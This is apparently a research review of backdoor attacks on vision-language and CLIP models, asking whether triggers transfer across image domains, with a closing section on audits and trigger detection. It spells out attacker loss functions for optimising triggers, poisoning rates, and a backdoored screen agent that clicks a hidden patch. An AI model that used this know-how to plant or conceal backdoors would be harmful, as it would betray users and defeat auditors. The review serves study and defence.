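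In a dataset this large, a rate of 0.2% amounts to 700 poisoned examples. The main experiments, with probably 20,000 to 40,000 training examples, would have had 1,000 to 2,000 poisoned examples at a rate of 5%, and 200 to 400 at 1%. For BadNets, Blended and LowFrequency, the COCO success rate with 700 poisoned examples falls between the earlier results for 1% and 5%. BadNets, for instance, succeeded on 75.22% of images at 1%, 81.32% in the new test and 99.52% at 5%. The number of poisoned examples may therefore matter more than their share of the data, although the datasets also differ in other ways. If so, adding clean data gives less protection than one would expect from the lower percentage.

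The test is also a poor measure of transfer between image domains because the training mixture includes ordinary web images. In the earlier Expressionism mixture, a few unaltered photographs were enough to restore most of BadNets' success.

The MABA figures have a more basic problem. All six clean CIDEr scores and all three COCO success rates in this test are identical to those Liang and colleagues published in June 2024 for the centred oval, and the Flickr30K success rates agree to within 0.1 percentage points. MABA*'s figures match those of another June 2024 trigger, OursFrequency, in all six CIDEr scores and, allowing for rounding, five of the six success rates. OursFrequency boosts yellow tones and weakens fine detail across the image, and it has no text trigger. The LLaVA results show the same two matches.

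Separate training runs would almost never agree to two decimal places so many times, so the 2025 tables probably contain the older results under new names, perhaps by mistake. If so, the 95.32% comes from one large oval placed without attribution, and the 99.98% comes from an image trigger, so the 99.98% isn't evidence that adding text helped. The ASR-G comparison doesn't have this problem for MABA, whose scores of 0.81 and 0.77 on OpenFlamingo differ from the centred oval's 0.98 and 0.83.

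## Triggers trained jointly with prompts in CLIP models

In *BadCLIP*, an earlier attack on CLIP, Bai, Gao and colleagues (2023) trained a faint noise pattern on photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. The pattern then worked on more than 99% of sketches, artistic renditions and satellite images, which casts doubt on the idea that a trigger optimised against a particular model transfers poorly.

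### Prompt learning with a frozen CLIP

CLIP compares an image with short class descriptions, such as "a photo of a dog". Prompt learning replaces the words around the class name with trainable context vectors and keeps both of CLIP's encoders frozen. Because training changes so little, it needs only a few labelled images. Bai and colleagues used 16 per class, with four context vectors.

CoOp, an early form of prompt learning, uses the same context vectors for every image. Its successor, CoCoOp, adds a small network that computes the context from the image's own vector, so two pictures of dogs get slightly different prompts. This helps with classes missing from the training data. Across 11 datasets, Bai and colleagues report an average accuracy of 71.7% on such classes for CoCoOp and 63.2% for CoOp.

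BadCLIP places its backdoor in a network of this kind. The attacker is a company that customers pay to do their prompt learning. It has CLIP's weights and controls the training, so it can calculate how a small change to the trigger would change the model's output.

The trigger δ is a single noise pattern the size of the image, and the attacker adds the same pattern to every triggered picture. Training adjusts δ and the network's weights θ to minimise this loss:

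min over θ and δ of E[ −log p_θ(t | x + δ) ] + E[ −log p_θ(y | x) ], with every value in δ between −ε and ε

E is the average over the training images, t is the attacker's target class, y is the correct class, and p_θ is the probability the model assigns to a class. The first term penalises any answer other than t on triggered images, and the second penalises wrong answers on clean ones. The limit ε is 4 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, which makes the trigger very hard to see. Its peak signal-to-noise ratio averaged 40.49 decibels. The squared error of Liang and colleagues' Blended trigger was about 400 times larger.

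Bai and colleagues first optimised the trigger alone for three epochs, using a network with random weights, and then trained the trigger and the network together for ten. Skipping the first stage hardly affected attack success but lowered clean accuracy by about two points.

The trigger shifts the image's vector, and because the network computes the context from that vector, it also shifts the text vectors of all the classes. Bai and colleagues compared the image vector with the target class's text vector when the trigger affected neither of them, only one, or both. On average, the two vectors were most similar when it affected both. In a two-dimensional projection, triggered images from different classes remained separate, which suggests that much of the attack's effect comes from the shift in the text vectors.

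### From ImageNet to sketches and satellite images

Bai and colleagues trained the trigger and the network on ImageNet, then tested them on four variants of ImageNet and ten other datasets. The table shows the most relevant results, with the accuracy of unmodified CLIP for comparison.

| Test images | Attack success | Clean accuracy | Unmodified CLIP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet photographs (source domain) | 99.93% | 70.77% | 66.73% |
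| ImageNetV2, newer photographs of the same classes | 100% | 63.93% | 60.83% |
| ImageNet-A, photographs that classifiers often get wrong | 100% | 49.67% | 47.77% |
| ImageNet-Sketch, sketches | 99.70% | 48.47% | 46.15% |
| ImageNet-R, renditions such as cartoons and paintings | 99.97% | 75.33% | 73.96% |
| DTD, close-ups of textures | 99.77% | 45.00% | 44.38% |
| EuroSAT, satellite images | 100% | 45.13% | 47.53% |

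From ImageNet to the sketches, clean accuracy fell by 22 percentage points and attack success by only 0.23. The BadNets patch on OpenFlamingo showed the opposite pattern, since captioning still worked on the new images but the backdoor mostly didn't. The BadCLIP figures are averages of three training runs, so they depend less on chance than the single results of Liang and colleagues.

The 100% result on EuroSAT is good evidence that the trigger still works on satellite images, but it doesn't show that an attacker could make the model mistake a forest for a motorway. In the transfer tests, the target was always the first class of the training set, which in ImageNet's usual order is the tench, a freshwater fish. EuroSAT's own classes are types of land use, so the tench must have been added to the possible answers, and a real land-use classifier wouldn't include it. *CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal,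 Anand and colleagues, 2026), which reproduced the attack, similarly added the target class to the test labels when measuring success on new classes.

### Fixed prompts and new classes

Bai and colleagues attribute the attack's generality to prompts that respond to the trigger. To test this, they trained a version with fixed context vectors, as in CoOp, so that the trigger could change only the image vector. They trained on half of the classes in each of 11 datasets and tested on both halves, with these average results:

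| Prompts | Attack success, training classes | Attack success, new classes | Clean accuracy, new classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed | 95.31% | 2.21% | 62.73% |
| Computed from each image | 99.52% | 99.02% | 69.86% |

With fixed prompts, the attack worked well on the training classes but almost never on new ones, plausibly because training had made the target score higher than only the class names used in training. A network that computes prompts from the image can change the context in front of every class name when the trigger is present, and this evidently favours the target over new names too.

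The experiment changed the classes but used images from the same dataset. It is therefore more relevant to EuroSAT, where both the class names and the images are new, than to ImageNet-Sketch, which has the same classes as ImageNet. A trigger with fixed prompts might transfer well to sketches. Bai and colleagues could have tested this with the models and data they already had, but they report no such result.

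Prompts that respond to the trigger don't fully explain why the backdoor transfers between domains. The network that generates the prompts receives only the image vector, so it can detect the trigger in a sketch only if the trigger shifts that vector in much the same way as it does for a photograph. This consistency probably comes from the frozen image encoder f. Comparing the shift f(x + δ) − f(x) between photographs and sketches, where x is the image and δ is the trigger, would test this.

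### The comparison with BadEncoder

Bai and colleagues also compared their method with *BadEncoder* (2021), an attack that alters the image encoder. The attacker adds a trigger to a set of extra, unlabelled images and fine-tunes the encoder until their vectors resemble that of a reference image, such as a photo of a truck. A classifier later trained on this encoder tends to label triggered images as trucks.

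The test used STL10, a dataset with ten classes of everyday objects and animals. BadEncoder succeeded on 99.96% of test images when it had 50,000 extra images from STL10, on 92.47% with 5,000, and on 17.39% with 1,000. When the 5,000 extra images came from SVHN, a collection of house numbers, it succeeded on 11.45%. A clean encoder gives the target answer, "truck", on about 10% of triggered STL10 images, so the backdoor had almost no effect. BadCLIP succeeded on 98.57% without extra images.

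BadEncoder's original experiments suggest that it can work across domains, despite the 11.45% result. When the attacker altered CLIP using small pictures of animals and vehicles from CIFAR-10, the backdoor succeeded on more than 99% of images from STL10, SVHN and a traffic-sign dataset. In another test, the attacker altered a smaller encoder using 10,000 food photographs, and the backdoor succeeded on 98.15% of STL10 images and 84.80% of SVHN images.

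The SVHN images of house numbers may be too narrow a set, or 5,000 of them may be too few. The choice of reference picture could also explain the result. In *BadEncoder*, success rates were 99.73%, 11.64% and 0.23% for three different pictures of trucks, because the attack fails if the final classifier doesn't label the reference picture as a truck. Clean accuracy was about three percentage points lower with the SVHN images than with the same number of STL10 images, so the classifier may have been more likely to mislabel the reference picture.

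The comparison is also not quite even, because BadCLIP learned its prompts from 16 labelled STL10 images per class. Its 98.57% result therefore involves no change of domain. The ImageNet experiments are much better evidence that BadCLIP transfers.

### Why this trigger transfers when others do not

BadCLIP's trigger is model-adaptive, like those of InputAware and DualKey, which had mixed results on OpenFlamingo. The experiments differ in at least four other ways:

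| | Bai and colleagues | Liang and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacker's control | The whole of prompt learning | The tuning data, with 5% of examples poisoned |
| Part that learns the backdoor | A two-layer network that computes prompts | The layers connecting image and language |
| Output | One class from a list | A caption in free text |
| Change of domain | From photographs to sketches, satellite images and others | From restyled images to photographs |

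No study has isolated any of these differences under a change of image domain, so their importance is a matter of judgement.

Control over training is probably a large part of the explanation. BadCLIP's loss includes every training image both with and without the trigger, giving the model pairs that differ only in the trigger. An attacker who poisons 5% of a dataset gives the model far fewer examples of the trigger and no such pairs. InputAware worked only about half the time on unaltered photographs, so its backdoor was already much weaker before the domain changed. Liang and colleagues attribute this weakness to InputAware's dependence on adjustments during training.

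But the attacker may not need to optimise the trigger. When Jindal and colleagues used the fixed Blended pattern with image-dependent prompts, the attack succeeded on 97.65% of images from new classes, slightly more than the 96.70% they measured for BadCLIP. Blended also transferred best on OpenFlamingo. The Blended and BadCLIP triggers both cover the whole image, so coverage could matter more than whether a trigger is fixed or adapted to the model.

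Liang and colleagues also froze their image encoder, so freezing can't be the whole explanation. The encoder's output may matter more. BadCLIP's network receives one vector for the entire image, which a full-size noise pattern can shift in a consistent direction, whereas OpenFlamingo's connecting layers receive many vectors for separate regions, only some of which a small patch affects directly.

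Classification may also be easier to attack than captioning, because the target class only has to score higher than the other classes on a list. EuroSAT's list has ten classes. An unsure classifier should also be easier to fool, and clean accuracy on EuroSAT was just 45%. But the attack can succeed without that uncertainty, since the trigger worked every time on Caltech101, a dataset of object photographs, where clean accuracy was 93.63%.

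The direction of the shift might also have helped BadCLIP. If photographs are harder to override than other images, a trigger strong enough for photographs should transfer to sketches more easily than a trigger trained on sketches would transfer to photographs. Training BadCLIP on ImageNet-Sketch and testing it on ImageNet, both of which Bai and colleagues already used, would check this.

BadCLIP also weakens the argument that a backdoor fails on new images because the model ties the trigger to the training domain. All of its training images came from ImageNet, yet the trigger worked far beyond that dataset. A backdoor may therefore work in other domains even if the attacker trained it on only one.

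### Later tests

The original paper tests BadCLIP on two newer versions of CLIP from the OpenCLIP project. The attack succeeded on 98.81% of images with the version that uses a pretrained language model as its text encoder, and on 99.90% with the version that has a much larger architecture. Both tests used UCF101, an action-recognition dataset, for training and testing, so the results show that the attack works on other models, but not whether it transfers between domains on those models.

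In *Beyond Native Success*, Xiang, Yang and Jiang (2026) reproduced BadCLIP with OpenCLIP software but OpenAI's original CLIP weights. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the attack succeeded every time when both the trigger and the poisoned prompts were present. With either one alone, success was about 10%, the rate expected by chance.

The backdoor therefore depends on how someone uses CLIP. Bai and colleagues found that when searches on Flickr30K used their prompts, a triggered image retrieved the attacker's target first 98.3% of the time. Xiang and colleagues measured a success rate of 0.1% in ordinary image-text retrieval. A customer who keeps the frozen encoders but discards the supplier's prompt network should lose the backdoor.

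One result in *Beyond Native Success* seems to contradict this. Xiang and colleagues report that the attack succeeds completely when another system reuses CLIP's image features, even though BadCLIP leaves the image encoder unchanged and they found that the trigger alone has no effect. Elsewhere they say the same downstream test used the prompt and trigger together, so the poisoned prompts were probably still present.

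*BadCLIP++* (2026) appears to build on a different attack, also called BadCLIP, which poisons CLIP's training data. It tests transfer by training new linear classifiers on the poisoned model's image features. The attack succeeded 99.99% of the time without a new classifier, 86.63% with one for CIFAR-100, and 72.91% with one for Oxford-IIIT Pet. The last two figures are based on answers in classes related to the original target, so they aren't directly comparable with the 100% that Bai and colleagues report on new datasets.

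*BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which the attacker supplies a poisoned main model and the customer learns the prompt, which is made of pixels, such as a border around the image. The attacker repeatedly learns a prompt as a customer might, then fine-tunes the model so that the trigger will work with that kind of prompt. On a ResNet50 classifier, the attack succeeded on 98.66% of CIFAR-10 images. However, the attacker needs training data similar to the customer's and so has to anticipate the image domain, which BadCLIP's attacker apparently doesn't have to do.

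None of these later studies repeats BadCLIP's test of transfer from ImageNet to sketches or satellite images, and none tests jointly trained prompts and triggers in a VLM that generates text answers. Its near-perfect results across domains still come only from CLIP classifiers whose prompts the attacker has trained.

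## Transfer between real datasets and to medical and satellite images

BadCLIP's trigger still worked on satellite images, but only in a classifier. For VLMs that write text, most tests with real images plant a backdoor using one public dataset and try it on another. These tests don't use an image generator, so generation artifacts can't affect the results. However, the datasets can be very similar. COCO and Flickr30K both consist of photographs from Flickr. VQAv2, a large set of questions about pictures, uses COCO photographs, and GQA, a similar set, uses images from a collection that overlaps heavily with COCO. Changing the dataset may therefore change the captions or questions much more than the images.

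### From Flickr30K to COCO

In *MTAttack*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025) planted six triggers on Flickr30K photographs and tested them on COCO photographs. They also trained and tested within each dataset, which gives two baselines. Success within Flickr30K shows whether the backdoor formed, and success within COCO shows how well the same kind of trigger can work on COCO photographs. Liang and colleagues' restyling experiments lack the first baseline for most triggers.

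Blended and WaNet were also used in those experiments. SIG adds faint stripes whose brightness follows a sine wave, and ReFool adds what looks like a reflection in a window. VL-Trojan and MTAttack optimise their triggers using the model's image encoder. The table shows success rates for attacks with one trigger and one answer chosen by the attacker.

| Trigger | MiniGPT-v2, within Flickr30K | MiniGPT-v2, within COCO | MiniGPT-v2, Flickr30K to COCO | LLaVA-1.5, within Flickr30K | LLaVA-1.5, within COCO | LLaVA-1.5, Flickr30K to COCO |
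| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blended | 98.0% | 95.6% | 45.0% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| SIG | 78.8% | 73.7% | 27.5% | 93.0% | 93.3% | 82.5% |
| ReFool | 89.2% | 94.1% | 67.2% | 97.9% | 95.7% | 96.7% |
| WaNet | 83.9% | 83.8% | 8.2% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| VL-Trojan | 94.4% | 98.6% | 90.2% | 99.9% | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| MTAttack | 98.1% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

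On LLaVA-1.5, switching datasets made little difference to any trigger except SIG, whose success rate fell by about 11 percentage points. WaNet never produced a working backdoor on that model. On MiniGPT-v2, the same switch more than halved Blended's success rate and reduced WaNet's to nearly zero.

Blended's result is surprising because the attack had stayed successful after restyling on all three models that Liang and colleagues tested. A weak training run could be responsible, since each rate seems to come from a single model. Sampling error is too small to explain the result. The rates are multiples of 0.1%, which suggests about 1,000 test photographs and a margin of error of around three points.

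The number of poisoned examples may also matter. Wang and colleagues mainly aimed to plant several triggers at once, each with its own answer, and each added trigger requires more poisoned images. With four Blended triggers, MiniGPT-v2 gave the trigger's assigned answer on 47.9% of triggered COCO images and one of the attacker's other answers on another 34.9%. A backdoor therefore activated on about 83% of the images, compared with 45% for the single trigger. The extra examples may have made the backdoor more general, although some of the four patterns may also be easier for the model to detect.

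MTAttack's own trigger lost nothing on either model, and its design offers a plausible reason. Before poisoning any data, the attacker adjusts the noise of each trigger to minimise this loss, averaged over clean images v:

−Σᵢ log [ exp s(i, i) / Σₖ exp s(i, k) ] + λ · Σᵢ ‖g(v + δᵢ) − pᵢ‖²

Here g is the image encoder, δᵢ is trigger i, pᵢ is a learned vector that represents images with that trigger, and p₀ represents clean images. The cosine similarity between g(v + δᵢ) and pₖ is s(i, k), and λ balances the two terms. The first term makes a triggered image's embedding more similar to the vector for its trigger than to the vector for clean images or any other trigger. The second term pulls the embeddings of all images with the same trigger towards one point.

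An image's own content can do little to interfere with a trigger that moves every image to roughly the same embedding. This should help the trigger work on a new dataset, provided the encoder treats the new images similarly. The attacker needs the victim's image encoder to make such a trigger, but many VLMs use public encoders. The two optimised triggers also transferred best on MiniGPT-v2, so BadCLIP is not the only model-adaptive attack that transfers well.

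On Qwen2.5-VL, VL-Trojan trained on Flickr30K succeeded on only 4.0% of Flickr30K images, so the backdoor had barely formed. Its 0.8% success rate on COCO therefore does not show that a working backdoor failed to transfer. When trained on COCO, it succeeded on 99.5% of COCO images. Blended trained on Flickr30K was also weak on that dataset, at 27.0%, and fell to 3.5% on COCO. MTAttack, also trained on Flickr30K, succeeded on 93.6% of Flickr30K images and 95.6% of COCO images.

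An attacker who controls training can poison a much larger share of the data. Lyu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Backdooring Vision-Language Models with Out-of-Distribution Data*, trained their attack, VLOOD, on 3,000 clean and 3,000 triggered examples from a dataset other than the user's. On BLIP-2, a backdoor trained on COCO with a small noise patch as its trigger succeeded on 99.9% of triggered images from Flickr8k and 99.7% from Flickr30K, and one trained on Flickr8k succeeded on 99.8% of triggered COCO images. There is no same-dataset rate for comparison, but any loss from changing datasets could be at most 0.3 percentage points. Keeping the backdoor inactive on clean images was harder. A backdoor trained on Flickr8k with a plain white square as its trigger worked on 99.2% of triggered COCO images, but the model also inserted the attacker's sentence on 32.8% of untriggered ones. VLOOD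 reduced this to zero, partly by penalising differences from the original model's output on clean images.

### A mismatch between image and question

In *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation*, Zhong, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained VLMs to give the attacker's answer when a question contradicts the picture. The trigger in their attack, BadSem, is this contradiction rather than a mark on the image. For a photograph of a cat in a green tie, the backdoored model answers "green" to a question about the cat's tie, but "Bomb" if the question refers to a dog's tie.

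Zhong and colleagues created colour and object mismatches by either changing a word in the question or editing the image. They trained on 5,000 clean examples and 250 mismatched ones from VQAv2 or GQA, then tested each model on both datasets. The table gives the average success rates across four models (LLaVA-1.5, Llama 3.2-Vision and two sizes of Qwen2-VL) and both kinds of mismatch, under the published labels.

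| How the mismatch was made | Tested on GQA, trained on GQA | Tested on GQA, trained on VQAv2 | Tested on VQAv2, trained on VQAv2 | Tested on VQAv2, trained on GQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Changed question | 99.8% | 85.4% | 99.9% | 96.2% |
| Edited image | 93.4% | 97.5% | 97.5% | 99.7% |

For changed questions, the loss was about 14 points when the backdoor moved from VQAv2 to GQA and 4 points when it moved from GQA to VQAv2. Zhong and colleagues suggest that GQA's more structured questions lead models to learn a concept rather than a pattern specific to the dataset.

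In 15 of 16 comparisons on edited images, models oddly did better on a dataset they hadn't trained on than models that had trained on it. The labels for the two kinds of mismatch are probably swapped in the transfer results. With the labels swapped back, the transferred backdoor beats the matching baseline in only 4 of all 32 comparisons, and always by less than two points. Two other tables in the paper also list success rates under the wrong variant's name, so another labelling error would not be surprising.

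After the correction, transfer is still asymmetric, but changed questions transfer better than edited images, rather than the reverse. Edited images would lose about 8 points from VQAv2 to GQA and 1 point from GQA to VQAv2, while changed questions would lose about 2 points and almost nothing, respectively. The explanation based on GQA's structure could still be right, but the experiment doesn't separate it from other differences between the datasets.

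Even with the right labels, this is weak evidence about image domains because the photographs overlap so much. The scoring is also lenient because it counts an example as a success if any one of several mismatches works. Models trained on colour mismatches rarely reacted to object mismatches, and vice versa, with success rates between about 1% and 21%, so they did not learn a general rule about contradictions.

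### Reasoning benchmarks with diagrams

Mathematical figures differ much more from everyday photographs. *ReShift* (Dou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this shift with an attack on VLMs that write out their reasoning. When the image carries the trigger, the model first reasons towards the correct answer, then writes a phrase such as "Wait, let me think" and reasons towards the attacker's answer instead. The attacker controls the training, which combines poisoned examples with reinforcement learning that rewards this switch.

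Dou and colleagues trained on A-OKVQA, which has questions about everyday photographs, and ScienceQA, which has school science questions, many with diagrams. On Qwen2.5-VL, the attack succeeded on 97% of triggered A-OKVQA examples and 100% of ScienceQA ones. They also tested the attack on MMMU, which has university-level questions from many fields, and MathVista, which has mathematical questions about figures and other images. It succeeded between 74% and 79% of the time on these two benchmarks.

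Some of those successes are coincidences, because the model also gave the attacker's answer on 12% to 14% of untriggered examples from the new benchmarks, compared with at most 4% on the original ones. The trigger therefore accounts for roughly 60 to 67 percentage points of the attack's success rate. The higher untriggered rate is expected with harder multiple-choice questions, since the model answered only about half of them correctly and some of its wrong answers would match the attacker's.

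The fall from nearly 100% also exaggerates the effect of the domain shift. In a supplementary experiment, Dou and colleagues planted the backdoor using mathematical datasets. After training on MathVista, it succeeded on 85% of triggered MathVista examples. The transferred backdoor's success rate was only 6 to 11 points lower. BadToken, an earlier attack that changes the answer without redirecting the reasoning, had a larger drop, from 77% after training on MathVista to about 50% after training on the other datasets.

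MMMU includes medical images, so the published rate is some evidence of transfer to medicine. But that rate is an average over all kinds of images, and the test set has only 500 examples. The source data also includes diagrams, so the result doesn't isolate transfer from photographs.

### Phone, web and desktop screens

Some VLM agents operate phones and computers by reading screenshots, so for them a domain can be a type of screen. In *VisualTrap*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked the step in which the model receives a description of a button or text field and returns its coordinates. They put a 20 × 20 pixel patch of noise at a random place in 10% of the training screenshots and replaced the correct coordinates with the patch's position. The trained agent tends to click on the patch, whatever the description. In one example, the patch was on an "Accept All" button, and the agent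 accepted cookies instead of searching for a laptop.

The training screenshots came only from websites and phones. On the ScreenSpot benchmark, the attack on the larger of two Qwen2-VL models still succeeded on 97.9% of desktop screens, compared with 98.2% of phone screens and 88.3% of web screens.

The results were very different on OmniACT, another benchmark, where GPT-4o planned the steps and the backdoored model located the buttons. The larger model's attack success rate was 87.5% on websites but 41.6% on desktops. The smaller model's rate fell by almost as much, from 82.2% to 39.0%. The larger model's clean task score was 35.8 on websites and 33.0 on desktops, so the backdoor weakened much more than the model's normal ability, as with the small patch in the restyling experiments.

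Ye and colleagues suggest that resolution is the reason, because OmniACT's desktop screenshots are much larger than the training images. A VLM shrinks an image that exceeds its size limit, and the patch shrinks with it. If the image's width and height are halved, a 20-pixel patch becomes 10 pixels wide and loses three quarters of its area. A large button can still be recognisable after the same reduction.

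Their other results fit this explanation. The attack stayed strong when they scaled images by factors between 0.5 and 2, but weakened at much higher resolutions. It also had high success on ScreenSpot, so the appearance of a desktop screen isn't enough to stop the backdoor. Scaling the patch along with the OmniACT screenshots would be a more direct test. If success recovered, image size rather than domain would explain the apparent failure to transfer. Image size could also affect transfer to satellite images and tissue slides, which are often much larger than web photographs.

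### Backdoored prompts in medical models

The medical studies provide good evidence that backdoors work on X-rays, but very little about whether backdoors transfer to X-rays from other kinds of images. BAPLe, a 2024 attack by Hanif and colleagues, is similar to BadCLIP but targets medical CLIP models and also adds a small patch to the image.

In *BAPLe++*, Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) reproduced the attack with 32 training images per class. It succeeded on at least 99.1% of triggered chest X-rays in all six combinations of model and dataset. On tissue slides, its success rate ranged from 82.0% to 98.2%. In each case the training and test images came from the same dataset, so these rates don't measure how well the attack transfers between image domains.

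Khan and colleagues, who also propose a defence, then took the backdoored prompt and trigger from one medical model and applied them unchanged to another. They score the result as the backdoor accuracy difference (BAD):

BAD = ASR with the model's own prompt and trigger − ASR with the borrowed prompt and trigger

A value near zero means the borrowed backdoor works about as well as one trained for that model. A second score is the same comparison for clean accuracy.

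On X-rays, backdoors transferred well from MedCLIP to BioMedCLIP, with BAD below 0.1, but weakened considerably in the other direction. BioMedCLIP's own backdoors succeeded on at least 99.6% of triggered images, so the transferred ones must have succeeded on roughly 90% or more. Transfer may have differed by direction because BioMedCLIP is easier to mislead. In the original BAPLe experiments, the BadNets patch succeeded on 94% to 100% of X-rays with BioMedCLIP, but only 28% to 51% with MedCLIP.

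Transfer between PLIP and QuiltNet, two models for tissue slides, was roughly equal in both directions but depended on the dataset. It was weakest on Kather (colorectal tissue) and strongest on DigestPath (digestive-system tissue). On DigestPath, BAD was near zero even though clean accuracy changed substantially. But BAD could also be near zero if a borrowed prompt made the model assign most images to the attacker's class, with or without the trigger. The share of clean images assigned to that class would show whether this happened.

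Khan and colleagues changed the model but kept the type of image the same. They compared X-ray models with each other and tissue models with each other, so they didn't test transfer between image domains, even from one type of medical image to another. A backdoored prompt that transfers from MedCLIP to BioMedCLIP on X-rays might still fail on tissue slides or photographs.

### From photographs to X-rays, satellite images and cartoons

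None of these six studies reports, among its main results, a test that backdoors an instruction-tuned generative VLM using photographs and then tries the trigger on medical, satellite or cartoon images. The closest tests differ from this in at least one important way.

The nearest evidence for satellite images and cartoons is from BadCLIP, whose results come only from a classifier. The restyling experiments used generative models but tested transfer in the opposite direction. The nearest result from a generative model for medical images is ReShift's combined rate on MMMU.

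These results suggest that a trigger could plausibly transfer to X-rays or satellite images if it covers the whole image or shifts the encoder's output in a consistent way. Transfer is harder to predict for a small patch, which failed on photographs after training on restyled images but worked on desktop screens in ScreenSpot. A larger change of domain does not necessarily reduce the attack's success more, since a patch of noise might be easier for the model to detect against the smooth, dark areas of an X-ray than in a busy photograph.

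### The size of the loss

For ordinary classifiers, Li and colleagues found that a change of style hurt performance about twice as much as a change of photo collection. The backdoor results show no such clear order. The table gives examples of small and large losses under each kind of shift. It excludes triggers that need a word in the question.

| What changed | Test | Small loss | Large loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
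| Style | Restyled images to COCO photographs, OpenFlamingo | Blended, 99.8% to between 98.4% and 99.2% | BadNets, 99.5% to between 7.7% and 14.3% |
| Photo collection | Flickr30K to COCO, LLaVA-1.5 | MTAttack, no loss | SIG, 93.3% to 82.5% |
| Photo collection | Flickr30K to COCO, MiniGPT-v2 | MTAttack, no loss | WaNet, 83.8% to 8.2% |
| Subject matter | Photographs and science diagrams to MathVista, Qwen2.5-VL | ReShift, 85% to between 74% and 79% | BadToken, 77% to about 50% |
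| Type of screen | Web and phone to desktop, Qwen2-VL | VisualTrap on ScreenSpot, no clear loss | VisualTrap on OmniACT, 87.5% to 41.6% |

The first four rows compare different training images on the same test dataset. The last row compares web and desktop screens for the same trained model, so part of the drop in that row may occur because desktop images are harder for any trigger.

The losses vary much more within each kind of shift than between kinds. Blended remained effective after a marked change of style on OpenFlamingo but lost half its success between two collections of Flickr photographs on MiniGPT-v2. The trigger and the model therefore seem to matter more than how different the images look to a person. The last two rows come closest to a change of subject matter and imaging method, but neither involves a new imaging method such as X-rays. The loss from such a change in a generative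 VLM could lie well outside the range in the table.

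## What transfer across domains means for testing and defence

A trigger that does nothing on an auditor's test images may still work on the user's images, so a clean result covers only the domains tested.

### A worked audit

Suppose an auditor suspects that certain triggers make a captioning model output "banana". The auditor adds each trigger to everyday photographs and reports a backdoor if at least 10% of the captions mention a banana. The table applies this rule to the success rates that Liang and colleagues published for OpenFlamingo after training on Expressionism images.

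| Trigger | COCO | Verdict from COCO | Flickr30K | Verdict from Flickr30K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadNets patch | 7.68% | Clean | 12.60% | Backdoored |
| InputAware | 32.70% | Backdoored | 7.90% | Clean |
| WaNet | 0.84% | Clean | 0.20% | Clean |

Both collections contain everyday photographs, yet each reveals a backdoor that the other doesn't. Liang and colleagues' heat maps suggest that the patch works on Expressionism images, so an auditor who used only COCO would approve a model with a working backdoor. It isn't clear that WaNet created a backdoor at all.

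The auditor could do better by comparing each triggered photograph with an untriggered copy. If a trigger succeeds with probability p, the chance that it fails on all n photographs is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about 0.03% for the patch on 100 COCO photographs. The auditor should see about eight captions with bananas for the triggered photographs and about one for the untriggered copies. This comparison would detect the patch despite its poor transfer, but not WaNet, because real bananas in the photographs could explain all of WaNet's successes.

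If none of 300 triggered photographs produces the attacker's answer, the trigger's success rate is probably below 1%. By the same formula, a trigger that works 1% of the time would fail 300 times in a row only about 5% of the time. This limit applies only to images like those 300, so testing 3,000 more photographs would not show how often the trigger works on X-rays.

The right test images also depend on who supplies the model's inputs. A hospital whose staff submit X-rays from its own machines should test on those X-rays. If anyone can upload an image, an attacker can choose the kind that makes the trigger work best, so testing on typical uploads isn't enough.

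### Searching for an unknown trigger

Auditors rarely know which trigger to try. CLIP-Inspector, a detection method by Jindal and colleagues, searches for a trigger in CLIP classifiers with learned prompts. It needs the model's weights, a list of possible target classes and about 1,000 unlabelled images from Open Images, a large photo collection. None of these images show the classes on the list. The search can succeed only if the backdoor also works on these unrelated images, so transfer helps the defender here.

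For each candidate class c, the method looks for a faint pattern δ that pushes every image towards that class:

min over δ of −(1/N) · Σ [ l_c(x + δ) − max over k ≠ c of l_k(x + δ) ], with every value in δ between −4/255 and 4/255

N is the number of images, and l_k is the similarity between an image x and class k. The loss is low when the images are much more similar to class c than to the next closest class. One pass through the images, with 32 updates to δ, is usually enough. In a clean model, few classes should be easy to reach this way, whereas a backdoor creates a shortcut to a particular class.

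On a Caltech101 model with the BadCLIP backdoor, the pattern found for the target class worked on 94.74% of images, 66 percentage points more than the best pattern for any other class. CLIP-Inspector combines each pattern's success rate and average loss into a score, and reports a backdoor if any class's score is at least two standard deviations above the mean across classes.

Jindal and colleagues trained one clean and four backdoored models on each of ten datasets, and CLIP-Inspector classified 47 of the 50 correctly. Labelling every model backdoored would have been correct for 40 of them, so the AUROC of 0.973 is more informative than the 94% accuracy. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 0.5. Neural Cleanse and Pixel Backdoor, two older methods that look for small or sparse triggers, had AUROCs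 of 0.495 and 0.687.

The three errors were a false alarm on a clean model that classifies aircraft types, a missed WaNet backdoor in a texture model and a missed BadCLIP backdoor in a model for EuroSAT's satellite images. Judging from the published counts, CLIP-Inspector also flagged the EuroSAT model with a WaNet backdoor because of the wrong class. Jindal and colleagues attribute the errors to classes that are hard for the models to distinguish.

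For EuroSAT, the number of classes may matter too. If two of its ten classes are equally easy to reach, neither can score above 2. With 50 classes, two such classes could each score almost 5. For the missed BadCLIP backdoor, the search found a pattern that worked on 99.60% of the unrelated images, so the miss was not a failure of transfer.

A direct comparison also suggests that the choice of images matters little for BadCLIP. Patterns found with images from the model's own dataset succeeded 98.6% of the time on average, compared with 95.3% for those found with Open Images. The largest gap was on the action-recognition dataset UCF101, where the rates were 99.0% and 83.7%. The number of images mattered more, as average success fell to 60% when the search used only 100.

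In Jindal and colleagues' reproduction, BadCLIP succeeded on 99.04% of images from the classes used in training, about two percentage points more than on new classes. The lowest new-class rate was 90.16%, on textures, and the rate on satellite images was 96.72%. In each test, both sets of classes came from the same dataset, so the kind of image hardly changed, although Jindal and colleagues call the result cross-domain transfer.

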